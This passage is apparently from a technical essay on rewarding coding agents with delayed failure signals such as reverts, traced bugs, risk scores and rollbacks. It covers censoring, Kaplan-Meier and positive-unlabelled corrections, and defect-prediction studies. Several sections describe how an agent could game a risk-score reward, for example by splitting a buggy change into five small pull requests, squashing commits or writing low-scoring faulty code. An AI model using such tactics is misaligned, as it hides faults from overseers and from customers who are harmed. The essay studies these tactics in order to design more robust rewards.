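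Bugs found late also differ in kind from those found early. *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* (Chen, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) examined 20 Apache projects and called a bug dormant if nobody reported it until after the next version came out. In the median version, 33% of the bugs were dormant, and 29.4% of the files that seemed clean contained a bug reported later. The researchers read 714 bug reports and found that dormant bugs came mostly from corner cases and wrong control flow, while the others came mostly from functions that did their job incorrectly. A reward with a short window would therefore teach an agent more about getting the main function right than about handling unusual cases.

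The wait continues after a bug is found, because SZZ can't trace the bug until it is fixed. *SoK* (2026) studied 6,946 kernel bugs that the automated testing service syzbot had reported and developers had fixed. The median time from crash to patch was 35 days, and 13% took more than a year. Agents that repair bugs face a further delay if a repair is incomplete. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that most incomplete security fixes in the kernel were discovered after 50 to 200 days, so a 30-day window would miss them.

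Reverts usually come sooner than traced bugs. The median time to a revert is a few weeks at Sony and a day or two in Android. A system that uses both signals needs a separate waiting time for each.

### Cases that are still open

Statisticians call a case right-censored when observation stops before the event of interest has been seen. Version C of the payment-retry change is right-censored on day 60. Its history so far shows that any revert or fix must come after day 60, but not whether one will come.

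Leaving such cases out makes recent code look good. In Qu's data, bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and those introduced in 2022 only 0.8 years. Qu points out that a bug from 2022 can't yet have lasted ten years, and prefers to compare the share found within one year, which rose from 0% to 69%. But this comparison is flawed too, because "Fixes:" lines only go back to 2013, so a 2010 bug fixed within a year could hardly enter the data. The 69% is also a share of only the 2022 bugs found by January 2026, and every later discovery will lower it. Some of the improvement may be real, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

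A team with a new agent would have the same problem. If the true median delay is 30 days and the team looks at one batch of changes after a week, the reverts it sees will have an average delay of about three and a half days. The team might then conclude that two weeks is more than long enough to wait. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the follow-up repairs came within a week, but this finding has a similar limit because they searched only the first 30 days.

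The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses the open cases for as long as somebody observed them. At each time $t_i$ when reverts occur, let $d_i$ be the number of reverts and $n_i$ the number of changes that were still unreverted and under observation just before. The estimated share that survives beyond time $t$ is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose a team merged 1,000 agent changes 90 days ago and another 1,000 changes 30 days ago. Programmers reverted 20 changes from each group within 30 days of merging, and they have since reverted another 15 from the older group. Dividing the 55 reverts by the 2,000 changes gives 2.75%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses both groups for the first 30 days, when 1,960 of 2,000 changes, or 98%, went unreverted. After that it uses only the 980 changes left in the older group, of which 965, or 98.5%, are still unreverted. Multiplying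 the two shares gives 96.5%, so the estimated revert rate within 90 days is 3.5%.

The estimate assumes that the newer changes will follow the same pattern after day 30 as the older ones did. That may not hold if the newer changes came from a different version of the agent. The estimate also can't extend past day 90, because nobody has observed any change for longer.

Palix and colleagues' data show how much the correction can matter. The median fault lifespan was just over a year in a plain count that included the faults still present at the end. The lowest Kaplan-Meier median that included the first version's faults was 1.5 years.

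### Code that goes before the fault is found

In version C, a colleague might replace the whole payment function on day 90 because the shop is changing providers. After that, nobody has a reason to revert the agent's commit, and a later bug fix can't touch its lines. The replacement is a competing event, one that prevents the event of interest from happening. Palix and colleagues found that 12% of the faults that disappeared before Linux 3.0 did so because developers removed the whole file.

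A competing event can be an unnoticed repair. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a memory error that entered the kernel in 2015. About a year later, a developer removed it while cleaning up error handling, and nobody recorded a security problem. Another commit brought the error back six months later, and it got a vulnerability number and a fix only after that. If the error had not returned, the 2015 commit would have had no vulnerability recorded against it.

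The Kaplan-Meier method can treat replaced code as censored, but the result then estimates how many faults would surface if nobody ever rewrote anything. The number that will surface in practice is called the cumulative incidence. If discovery and replacement each happen at a constant rate and independently of each other, and $h_d$ and $h_r$ are the times in which each alone would end half of the cases, the share of faults that somebody eventually finds is

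$$\frac{h_r}{h_d + h_r}$$

If people would take one year to find half the faults in unchanged code, and the project replaces half its code every three years, they eventually find 75% of the faults. If the project replaces half its code every year, they find 50%. An agent with the same fault rate in both projects would receive a third fewer penalties in the second, only because its code was replaced sooner.

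Two studies of agent code define the event differently. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, count any later change to a line or its deletion, and they stress that this doesn't imply a defect. Half of the lines that changed did so within about 40 days, so a line is often replaced before a slow bug has had time to show. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, sort the later commits by purpose and treat the purposes as competing events. They use Fine-Gray regression, which compares the cumulative incidence of one kind of event between groups while allowing for the others. Their approach is better suited to a reward, because a line removed to add a new feature doesn't count against its author.

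When an individual change is replaced, it is safest to record it as "closed, status unknown" with the date of replacement. Recording it as sound would reward the agent for code that nobody had long to test.

### What a week without a revert is worth

Suppose that programmers will eventually revert 4% of an agent's changes, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution with a median of 30 days. In that distribution, half of the remaining reverts arrive in every further 30 days. The share of eventual reverts that have arrived by day $t$ is

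$$c(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/30}$$

Programmers make about 15% of their eventual reverts within 7 days of the merge. Of 10,000 merged changes, they will eventually revert 400, but only about 60 by day 7. The other 340 are among the 9,940 changes not yet reverted, so each of those changes has a 3.4% chance of a later revert. The chance was 4% on the day of the merge, so a week without a revert has barely lowered it.

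The table's last column gives the number of changes needed to tell two kinds of work apart, relative to the number needed after waiting for every revert. It uses the formula from the section on attribution errors, with no false alarms and a miss rate of $1 - c(t)$.

| Days since merge | Eventual reverts already visible | Reverted so far | Chance that an unreverted change is reverted later | Data needed |
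|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 6.9 times |
| 30 | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 times |
| 60 | 75% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.3 times |
| 90 | 88% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 1.1 times |
| 180 | 98% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 1.0 times |

If reverts behaved like this, waiting one to three months would be sensible, and there would be little reason to wait half a year. Bugs need a far longer wait, since even a one-year window would have missed 43% of the kernel bugs in Qu's data.

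Counting every change with no revert or bug by day 7 as sound would put the revert rate at 0.6% instead of 4%. As with attribution errors, the ranking of different kinds of work would stay the same if they all had the same delays, but different delays can reverse it. Suppose 3% of an agent's interface changes are faulty and half of those faults surface within 5 days, while 6% of its changes to background jobs are faulty and half of those faults take more than 60 days to surface. Penalties assigned on day 7 would fall on 1.9% of the interface changes and 0.5% of the background job changes. The two rates would not be equal until day 60, and before then training would favour changes to background jobs, even though they are faulty twice as often.

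### Treating silence as a missing label

Machine learning has a name for data of this sort. In positive-unlabelled data, some cases are known to be positive and the status of the rest is unknown. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to learn from such data if every positive case has the same chance $c$ of receiving a label. For a change with features $x$, such as its size and the files it touches,

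$$P(\text{label} \mid x) = c \; P(\text{faulty} \mid x)$$

A model that predicts labels ranks changes correctly, and dividing its output by $c$, the fraction of faulty changes that have a label, gives the probability of a fault. For commits, $c$ grows with the time since the merge. If 0.6% of one group have a label after 7 days and 2% of another have one after 30 days, the two groups may be equally faulty. A training system therefore has to store the age $t$ of each change and divide by $c(t)$.

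Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ by averaging the model's predictions over known positives. This requires that any case resembling a known positive is certainly positive too. Code rarely meets that condition, because one edit that shortens a waiting time can cause customers to be charged twice while many similar edits are fine. $c(t)$ therefore has to be estimated from measured delays.

Their method also gives a way to use the unlabelled cases. Each enters the training data twice, as a faulty example with weight $w$ and as a sound one with weight $1-w$, where

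$$w = \frac{1-c}{c} \cdot \frac{P(\text{label} \mid x)}{1 - P(\text{label} \mid x)}$$

On day 7 of the example, where the outcome is a revert, $w$ is 5.7 × 0.006, or 0.034, the same 3.4% as before. The 60 visible reverts plus 3.4% of the 9,940 other changes give the correct total of 400.

The weights have to be specific to each kind of work. Suppose a team gives −1 to every reverted change and the overall average, −0.034, to every other change. If the true revert rates of two kinds of work are 8% and 2%, their average rewards on day 7 will be −0.046 and −0.037. The overall level is about right, but the difference between the two kinds is less than 0.01 instead of 0.06, and the policy gradient depends on that difference.

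The earlier correction for attribution errors also works here. It leaves unreverted changes at 0 and divides the penalty by $c(t)$, so on day 7 a reverted change would get −1/0.149, or −6.7. The average rewards are then −0.08 and −0.02, which are the correct values, and the correction doesn't require an estimate of the fault rate. However, the rewards are noisier, because a few very large penalties now represent all the reverts still to come. The correction therefore requires about seven times as much data, as shown in the table's last column. If the delays differ between kinds of work, each kind also needs its own $c(t)$. In the earlier example, the correct penalty on day 7 is −12.9 for background jobs and −1.6 for interface changes.

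### Estimating the rate and the delay together

So far the delay curve has been given. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, estimates it along with the event rate. In advertising, a person may click on an advertisement today and buy the product two weeks later, so a click without a purchase is not yet a failure. Applied to code, the model says that a change with features $x$ will eventually fail with probability $p(x)$, and that a failure arrives at rate $\lambda(x)$ per day. A change that failed after $d$ days contributes this to the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data:

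$$p(x)\,\lambda(x)\,\exp(-\lambda(x)\,d)$$

A change that hasn't failed after $t$ days contributes

$$1 - p(x) + p(x)\,\exp(-\lambda(x)\,t)$$

The first part, $1 - p(x)$, is the probability that it will never fail, and the rest is the probability that it will fail later. In version C on day 60, with the rates from the revert example, the two parts are 0.96 and 0.01, so the chance of a later revert is 0.01/0.97, or about 1%.

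Fitting the model means choosing $p$ and $\lambda$ to maximize the product of all these terms. A change merged this morning has almost no effect on $p$, because its term is close to 1 whatever $p$ is. A change that has gone 7 days without a revert or traced bug lowers the estimate of $p$ about a seventh as strongly as one that is certainly sound, and after 60 days about three-quarters as strongly. The model therefore needs no fixed cutoff after which such a change counts as sound.

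Estimating the eventual failure rate requires data on old changes. Suppose that 4% of changes eventually fail, with a median delay of 30 days, or that 8% fail, with a median delay of 63 days. In both cases, 0.6% of changes fail by day 7, spread almost evenly over the week. By day 90 the totals are 3.5% and 5.0%, which a large sample would distinguish, but no statistical method can distinguish the two cases from the first week alone.

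The exponential curve is an assumption as well. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that it fits the lifetimes of vulnerabilities well up to about 5,000 days, but it fits Qu's kernel bugs badly. An exponential distribution with a median of 0.7 years would leave 0.7% of bugs undiscovered after five years, but the actual share was 13.5%. Many kernel bugs surface quickly and a sizeable minority take very long, so someone relying on a model fitted to the early ones would treat old code as safe too soon. A mixture model with a fast and a slow group of bugs would probably fit better.

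In Chapelle's likelihood, a change whose fault never surfaces is treated the same as a sound change, and both fall under $1 - p(x)$. The model therefore estimates the share of changes whose faults somebody will catch, which can be much smaller than the share that are faulty.

### Code that few people run

All these corrections assume that faults of the same age in the same kind of work are equally likely to surface, but people find bugs where they use the software. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (Herraiz, Shihab and colleagues, 2011), a study of the Linux distribution Debian, argues that widely deployed programs have more reported defects for this reason. In Qu's data, bugs in the kernel's drivers for CAN, a network used in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, compared with 1.1 years for those in the heavily tested BPF subsystem. Timing faults, which appear only when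 two operations happen to coincide, lasted 5.1 years. Palix and colleagues found that faults likely to crash or hang the system in normal use had the shortest lives.

Statisticians would say that the labels are not missing at random. The label probability becomes

$$P(\text{label} \mid x, t) = c(x,t)\;P(\text{faulty} \mid x)$$

and a low label rate may mean good code or code that nobody runs. The two factors can't be separated without some outside information about how much testing or use the code gets.

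For version C, the shop's payment records could supply it. Assume that 10% of changes like this one are faulty, and that the fault would charge a customer twice whenever the provider takes between 5 and 30 seconds to answer, which happens in one payment in 5,000. Assume also that half of the affected customers complain. If the code were faulty, a shop that handled 20,000 payments in the 60 days would expect two complaints and have a 13.5% chance of receiving none. Receiving none therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 1.5%. A shop with 500 payments would expect only 0.05 complaints, so receiving none lowers the probability only to 9.6%.

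Sixty days without a revert or bug is strong evidence for a change whose lines run often, but almost worthless for one whose lines rarely run. A training system that can count how often the changed lines have run should use that count instead of calendar time, or at least alongside it. Public repositories rarely contain such counts, but the number of downloads or the activity in the bug tracker is a rough substitute. Code with no sign of use should stay unlabelled.

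### Agent code has no long record yet

Nobody has been able to observe the long tail for agent code. Rahman and colleagues used pull requests opened by 1 August 2025 and followed their lines until the end of that year, with a median follow-up of about 218 days for lines that hadn't changed by then. Xia and Miller's window runs from May 2025 to the end of May 2026, so their oldest lines had been in place for only 13 months. By comparison, half of the vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied took about three years to disappear.

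The later part of a delay curve for agent code therefore has to come from data on code that people wrote. That data could overstate or understate how long faults in agent code take to surface. Agents might make more mistakes that show at once, such as calling a function that doesn't exist, and fewer that show up later. Or, because agents usually run the tests before they submit a change, the remaining faults might be mostly ones that tests don't catch, which would take longer to surface.

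The speed of discovery could also change if AI tools get better at finding old bugs, though an earlier advance in automatic bug-finding gives reason for caution. Fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of generated inputs, came into wide use for open-source software around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the lifetimes of memory-related kernel vulnerabilities to rise briefly as fuzzers exposed old ones, then fall. They found no such pattern by 2020, partly because new fuzzing techniques kept turning up very old bugs. Their data cover only numbered vulnerabilities, and many bugs that fuzzers find never get a number.

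A burst of discoveries would also distort the reward temporarily. If a new tool found three old faults in the shop's code on day 200, the agent that wrote them would receive three penalties at once, although its recent work might be no worse than before. If the team recorded how each bug was found and when each tool came into use, it could estimate a separate delay curve for the period after the new tool arrived.

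## Can a prediction made at commit time replace the wait?

In version B of the payment-retry example, the double charges took 55 days to appear. Just-in-time defect prediction would have estimated the risk on day 0, and a training system could use that estimate as an immediate penalty, such as −0.1 for a predicted risk of 10%.

### What the predictors look at

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013) rated individual changes because flagging whole files leaves developers with too much code to search. Their inputs were the size of a change, its spread over files, the history of those files and the author's experience, all of which can be measured without interpreting the code. Cutting the payment function's waiting time from 30 seconds to 5 and restoring it to 30 both replace one line in one file, so the inputs would be almost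 the same for the bug and its repair.

These predictors usually learn from SZZ labels, so they also learn SZZ's mistakes. Nam and colleagues cite a study in which 14.3% of the examples were still mislabelled after a language model helped filter the bug reports. If SZZ wrongly labels large commits as bug-introducing more often than small ones, a predictor will also overestimate the risk of large commits.

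Later models take the commit message and the changed lines as input. The first used purpose-built neural networks, and more recent ones adapt language models already trained on code, such as CodeBERT. In the comparisons that Nam and colleagues review, the adapted models outperformed the earlier ones, but most of those comparisons used SZZ labels.

### Scores under realistic conditions

A fair test trains the predictor only on information that would have been available when it made its prediction. If researchers divide commits into training and test sets at random, the model can learn from commits made after the ones it is tested on. *Predicting Defective Visual Code Changes in a Multi-Language AAA Video Game Project* (2023) therefore recommends splitting the data by date. Even then, the training labels may depend on later discoveries. If somebody in June traces a bug to a commit from February,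 that label would not have been available to a predictor running in March. *IRJIT* cites earlier work in which ignoring this delay gave false estimates of performance.

The share of faulty commits also affects how well a predictor performs. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) compared the usual test setting with one in which the predictor must classify every commit in a project. Performance fell significantly in the second setting because so few commits introduced a vulnerability.

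For agent code, the information available at the merge seems to be a weak predictor of defects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged agent pull requests that later needed a verified fix with those that didn't. The two groups had nearly the same review time, number of commits, number of review comments and amount of code changed after the first submission. The researchers also cite a model that reads the code and predicts whether someone will modify it after the merge. Its AUC is 0.671, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen modified pull request above a randomly chosen unmodified one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of those modifications were unrelated to defects.

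### ReDef and the reversed changes

Nam and colleagues built ReDef to test predictors on cleaner labels than SZZ provides. From 22 large C and C++ projects, they took single-function commits that a later commit had reverted by hash. This gave 6,257 candidates, of which 3,164 remained after GPT-4o removed reverts with unclear or harmless reasons. Two researchers then checked 100 of the remaining labels by hand and judged 92 correct, five ambiguous and three wrong. They relied mainly on the same commit messages that GPT-4o had read, so the 92% measures how often the labels match the developers' stated reasons, which may be incomplete.

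The sound examples came from the same projects and periods. A change qualified only if none of the next five commits to the function contained words such as "revert" or "fix bug", and if the function had at least one later edit, as a sign that it was in use. GPT-4o screened these too, which left 10,268. The manual check did not cover this group, and a bug that surfaced after the fifth commit would have gone unnoticed.

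The researchers split each project's commits by date and trained four code models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They then reversed some of the changes to test whether the models understood them. For example, reversing a fix that adds a check for a missing value produces a change that removes the check. Almost two-thirds of the sound examples were bug fixes, so a model that understood them should have changed many of its answers after the reversal.

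In the clearest version of this test, the models trained on correct data, and the labels "added" and "deleted" were swapped only in the test set. The last row of the table is a calculated comparison.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision after reversal | F1 after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.308 | 0.557 | 0.395 | 0.307 | 0.392 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.258 | 0.567 | 0.354 | 0.243 | 0.341 |
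| Flagging every change | 0.236 | 1.000 | 0.381 | 0.236 | 0.381 |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues. The evidence is convincing for CodeBERT, which did somewhat better than chance and kept its whole advantage when additions became deletions. It may have learned which functions or words tend to appear in reverted commits. Qwen2.5 is harder to judge because its advantage was small to begin with, though it lost most of it. Even the best F1 is barely above the score for flagging every commit, although the paper describes all the models as substantially better than random baselines.

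CodeBERT's results imply that it flags about 39% of sound changes and misses 44% of faulty ones. ReDef contains about one faulty change for every three sound ones, a far higher share than in an ordinary project. If 400 of 10,000 changes were faulty, CodeBERT would flag about 220 of those and 3,700 sound ones, so only 6% of the penalties would fall on faulty changes. By the formula used for attribution errors, training would then need about 200 times as much data as with perfect labels. With the same 4% of changes faulty, acting on the reverts visible after one week would need only 6.9 times as much data as with perfect labels.

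A stronger predictor would do better. ReDef contains difficult cases that professional programmers initially accepted, the models saw only one function at a time, and a yes-or-no flag discards some of the information in a risk score. A current frontier model that can search the whole repository might find many bugs that CodeBERT can't. But more data would not remove errors that depend on the kind of change, which are the ones an agent could learn to exploit.

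### Risk scores in industry

The best-documented industrial system is Meta's Diff Risk Score, which estimates the chance that a proposed code change (a "diff") will cause a severe production incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions on past changes, measuring what share of incidents Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes. The production model at the time was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability. The best alternative was a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on Meta's code changes and then on examples that had or hadn't caused incidents. Its figures below are calculated from the published ratios.

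| Changes held back | Incidents caught by logistic regression | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Without training on incidents, the language models caught fewer incidents than the regression did. The trained model is clearly useful, since randomly selecting 5% of changes would catch only 5% of incidents. But if its predictions were used as a penalty, most of the penalized changes would still be sound. If one change in 1,000 caused an incident, only about one in 190 of the changes it ranked in the riskiest 5% would cause one.

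According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), the score has helped the company eliminate major code freezes, periods when developers may not release changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that also uses the score. RADAR lets a change into the codebase without human review if the change passes fixed rules, has a low enough risk score and passes a language model's review of the code. It had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate.

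Those ratios don't measure the effect of the score, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge. RADAR selects simple work such as removing unused code, which would probably have failed less often anyway. The figures suggest that the whole system picks out safe changes well, but they don't show what would happen if an agent learned to make its changes look safe.

Good training labels are scarce even at large companies. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study from Amazon's Prime Video, started with 377 reports in which engineers had traced an incident to a change. Parsing the reports and restricting the sample to the 40 packages with the most cases left 100 code reviews. These labels are much more trustworthy than SZZ's, but 100 examples are very few for training a model to recognize dangerous code.

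### When would a lower score mean fewer bugs?

In statistics, a surrogate is a quick measure that stands in for a slower outcome. A surrogate used to sort changes by risk only has to correlate with later failures. One used as a reward has to meet a stricter condition, because training changes the agent's behaviour to improve the score. Those changes in behaviour must also reduce the number of faults.

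For a policy $\pi$ and a predicted risk $s$, the share of faulty changes is

$$P_\pi(\text{faulty}) = \sum_s P_\pi(s)\;P_\pi(\text{faulty} \mid s)$$

The agent's fault rate depends on how often its changes receive each score and how often changes with that score are faulty. Training pushes the agent towards changes that score low. This reduces faults if low-scoring changes are safer and remain as safe as before. If the agent learns to write faulty changes that score low, more of the low-scoring changes will be faulty, which can cancel the gain. A test on past commits measures how often changes with a given score are faulty only for the people or agents who wrote those commits.

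Better calibration doesn't solve this. If a predictor is calibrated, 10% of the changes it rates at 10% risk turn out to be faulty. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) found that Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed outcomes, notably reduced the miscalibration of existing predictors. That would make penalty sizes more accurate for today's code. But the curve has to be refitted whenever the agent's behaviour changes, and it normally doesn't alter how the predictor ranks changes by risk.

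The agent must also keep doing the same amount of useful work. A model that only edits comments would have an excellent risk score.

The closest thing to a test of this condition is a randomized trial at Meta, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and assigned an extra reviewer to about half of them. Developers in that group also saw a warning if they tried to merge without resolving the risk. Compared with the control group, the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher, processing time was 0.45% longer, developers abandoned 13% more changes, and reviewers wrote 6% more comments.

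The intervention lowered the score, and the extra comments make it plausible that some of the code itself improved. But the trial did not report whether incidents fell. Paraspatki and colleagues warn that the score is a model's output and that a lower score may not mean fewer incidents. Developers also had a reason to get below the threshold, because that spared them the extra review.

A large company could test this directly by training two versions of a coding agent, only one with the predicted risk in its reward, then giving them similar tasks and waiting for the real outcomes. If 4.5% of merged changes normally needed a repair, a standard calculation shows that the test would need about 2,500 merged changes per version to detect a reduction of one third, and more than 30,000 to detect a reduction of one tenth. It would need many more to detect a reduction in severe incidents, because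 they are far rarer.

### One change split into five

Suppose that the agent's payment-retry edit is part of a larger task that changes 200 lines in five files. A simple predictor, invented for this example, calculates the risk $\hat p$ from the number of lines $n$ and the number of files $m$:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = -4 + 0.01\,n + 0.2\,m$$

For the whole task, the right-hand side is −1, a risk of 27%. If the agent instead submitted five pull requests, each with 40 lines in one file, the right-hand side would be −3.4 for each, a risk of 3.2%.

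| | One pull request | Five pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of each | 27% | 3.2% |
| Average reward per pull request | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| Total reward for the task | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| Final code | Can charge customers twice | Can charge customers twice |

The five merges produce the same code as the single merge, including the bug, but the average penalty per merge is 88% lower and the total is 40% lower. If the system penalized only changes with a risk above 20%, the five merges would receive no penalty.

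Splitting a change can help, because a reviewer may notice a mistake in 40 lines that they would miss in 200. This may partly explain the old link between size and bugs. If so, the agent would deserve some of its better score, but only if somebody reviews the pieces, and many agent pull requests have no recorded human review. Scoring all the changes for a task together would stop the agent from improving its score by splitting, but it might find other ways, such as moving an edit to a file with a cleaner history.

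### Ways to make a predictor safer

One defence is to restrict the predictor to inputs that the agent can't easily alter. That rules out the number of pull requests and the number of commits. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same repository and for the same number of files, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. This was the clearest warning sign they found, but an agent could remove it by combining its commits before submitting them.

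The inputs that remain, such as a file's record of past incidents or the importance of its service, mostly describe the task. When a training system compares several attempts at one task, these inputs are nearly the same for every attempt, so subtracting the average reward cancels nearly all of their effect and the agent learns almost nothing from them. When the system compares different tasks, the agent learns to avoid important files. I know of no test of a predictor restricted to these inputs. At Meta, Abreu and colleagues instead preferred inputs that developers could act on, and the company's review page lists steps that would lower the score.

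Another option is to retrain the predictor as real outcomes arrive. It would stop treating the small pull requests as safe after enough of them turned out to be faulty. Defect prediction studies such as *IRJIT* update their models as labels come in, but they test those models on historical commits, whose developers had nothing to gain from a low score. An agent in training could exploit an error in the predictor until the labels arrive, which could be hundreds of versions later at Cursor's pace of release. The same limit applies to the critic that Wang and colleagues trained to score agents' work.

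For automated sources, Meta checks the track record as well as the score. An agent's changes can skip human review only if the preset instructions it followed have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and have a low revert rate. A bad record disqualifies a set of instructions even if another set that produces identical edits still qualifies. This rule lets late evidence overrule the prediction, but Adams and colleagues don't report how much it contributes to RADAR's safety record.

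The evidence is strongest for using the predictor to decide which changes people should examine first. Meta measured this ability directly in tests on past incidents, and its randomized trial showed that reviewers do more work on the changes the predictor selects. In this role, a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, and the reward can depend on what the reviewer finds.

If a team rewarded the agent only on changes with high scores, though, the agent could again avoid penalties by getting low scores, so some inspections have to be random. Suppose 400 of 10,000 changes are faulty, and the team can inspect 1,000 changes and recognizes every fault in them. Random selection would find about 40 faults. If the predictor ranked ordinary faults as well as Meta's model ranks incidents, inspecting the riskiest 500 changes would find about 105, and inspecting a random 500 of the other 9,500 would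 find about 15 more. Each randomly inspected change would count 19 times in the reward because it stands for 19 changes. The agent would then gain nothing on average by moving a faulty change out of the high-risk group, and the team would have about 120 confirmed faults to learn from, three times as many as with random selection alone.

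## Do change failure rate and rollbacks give a better signal?

Many companies monitor their software closely after each deployment and roll back a new version within minutes if it causes problems. Their records show real failures rather than predicted ones, often before anybody has merged a fix. But a deployment usually contains many changes, and its failure doesn't show which one should be penalized.

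### What DORA measures

The usual definitions come from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that studies how organisations build and run software. *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines the change failure rate as the share of deployments that require immediate intervention, usually a rollback or an urgent fix. Failed deployment recovery time is the time a team takes to recover from such a deployment. The rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and caused by a production incident.

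In version B of the payment-retry example, where customers were charged twice, the deployment that released the agent's change needed no immediate intervention, so it doesn't count as a failure under a strict reading of the change failure rate. The unplanned deployment of the fix on day 60 raises the rework rate, but that rate counts repairs without linking them to the changes that made them necessary.

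DORA collects its figures by survey. It asks roughly what percentage of changes or releases degrade the service and then need a remedy, and what percentage of deployments in the past six months were unplanned and addressed a user-visible bug. A company can instead calculate the rates by matching deployments to incidents in its own logs. Harvey advises that precise data may not be worth the initial investment for a team that only wants to improve. A reward would need the logs, because a survey answer can't be tied to a particular deployment.

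DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) gives the distribution of answers:

| Rate | Respondents reporting this change failure rate | Respondents reporting this rework rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 2–4% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| 4–8% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| 8–16% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 16–32% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| 32–64% | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| Over 64% | 5.9% | 7.3% |

About 83% of DORA's respondents report a change failure rate above 4%, the figure that DX, a vendor of engineering measurements, uses as the industry benchmark. The two groups of companies probably differ, and they may also define failure differently. About 57% of DORA's respondents restore service in less than a day, but 15% need more than a week.

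DORA's definitions have also changed. According to Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, DORA's recovery measure didn't distinguish failures caused by software changes from those caused by events such as a data centre outage until 2023. A company that still uses the older definition would be mixing faults in its code with outages its code didn't cause.

### AI use and delivery stability

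DORA's 2025 survey ran from 13 June to 21 July and had nearly 5,000 respondents. It measured AI adoption by asking how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it when they had a problem. Among people with similar traits, environments and processes, those who had adopted AI more reported higher delivery instability, which combines the change failure rate and the rework rate.

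DORA charts the size of this difference but doesn't give the number. The chart's scale ends at 0.20 standard deviations of instability per standard deviation of AI adoption, so the difference can't be much larger than that. The previous year's report, which TechTarget says surveyed 3,000 people, estimated that instability rose by 7.2% for every 25% increase in AI adoption. The two reports use different units, so comparing them doesn't show whether the problem grew or shrank.

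A more recent figure comes from a sample calculator in DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. InfoQ (2026) explains that the rise is an assumption of the calculator, not a measured result.

The 2025 finding is weak evidence about coding agents in particular, since 61% of respondents never used AI in a largely unsupervised mode. It also doesn't show that AI-assisted code is worse. In the same analysis, higher AI adoption went with higher ratings of code quality, and DORA suspects that the instability comes from testing and release processes that haven't kept up with the volume of changes.

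Change failure rate can rise because deployments get larger, even if the commits are no worse. If each commit has a 0.25% chance of breaking its deployment, a deployment of 20 commits fails 4.9% of the time. If AI helps the team write more code and each deployment grows to 25 commits, the failure rate rises to 6.1%.

### Taking a change out of service without a revert

A rollback returns the running system to an earlier version, while a revert changes the code in the repository. A rollback leaves the faulty commit on the main branch, so the next deployment will bring it back unless somebody reverts or repairs it first. If the team only reverts the commit, the faulty code keeps running until they deploy again. In an emergency, programmers often roll back first because it's faster, then decide what to do about the code.

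A rollback removes everything that the failed deployment added. If one of the deployment's 40 commits was faulty, the rollback also removes the 39 sound ones, most of which will return unchanged in the next deployment. A rollback is therefore very weak evidence against any particular commit it removes.

Rollbacks also work only for faults that appear soon after deployment. If the customer complains about a double charge on day 55, returning to the day 54 version won't help, because it already contains the agent's change. Returning to the version from before day 0 would also remove eight weeks of other people's work.

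Many teams limit the damage with a staged release, in which a new version first serves a small share of users and then, if nothing goes wrong, everyone. This gives early evidence of frequent faults. The shop with 20,000 payments in 60 days handles about 333 a day. If it tried the agent's change on 5% of payments for one day, about 17 payments would go through the new code. A fault that affects one payment in 5,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing, so passing this stage would provide almost no evidence about the double charges.

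A feature flag is a setting, stored outside the code, that turns part of a program on or off while it runs. The agent could have put the faster retry behind one:

```python
wait = 5 if flags.is_on("fast_retry") else 30
reply = provider.charge(order, wait=wait)
```

On day 55 somebody turns the flag off, and the double charges stop within seconds. Turning it off requires no commit, deployment or rollback, so the repository looks the same as in version C, where nothing has gone wrong. Months later, a programmer may delete the unused setting in a commit called "Clean up old flags". Neither a revert detector nor SZZ would link that commit to a failure.

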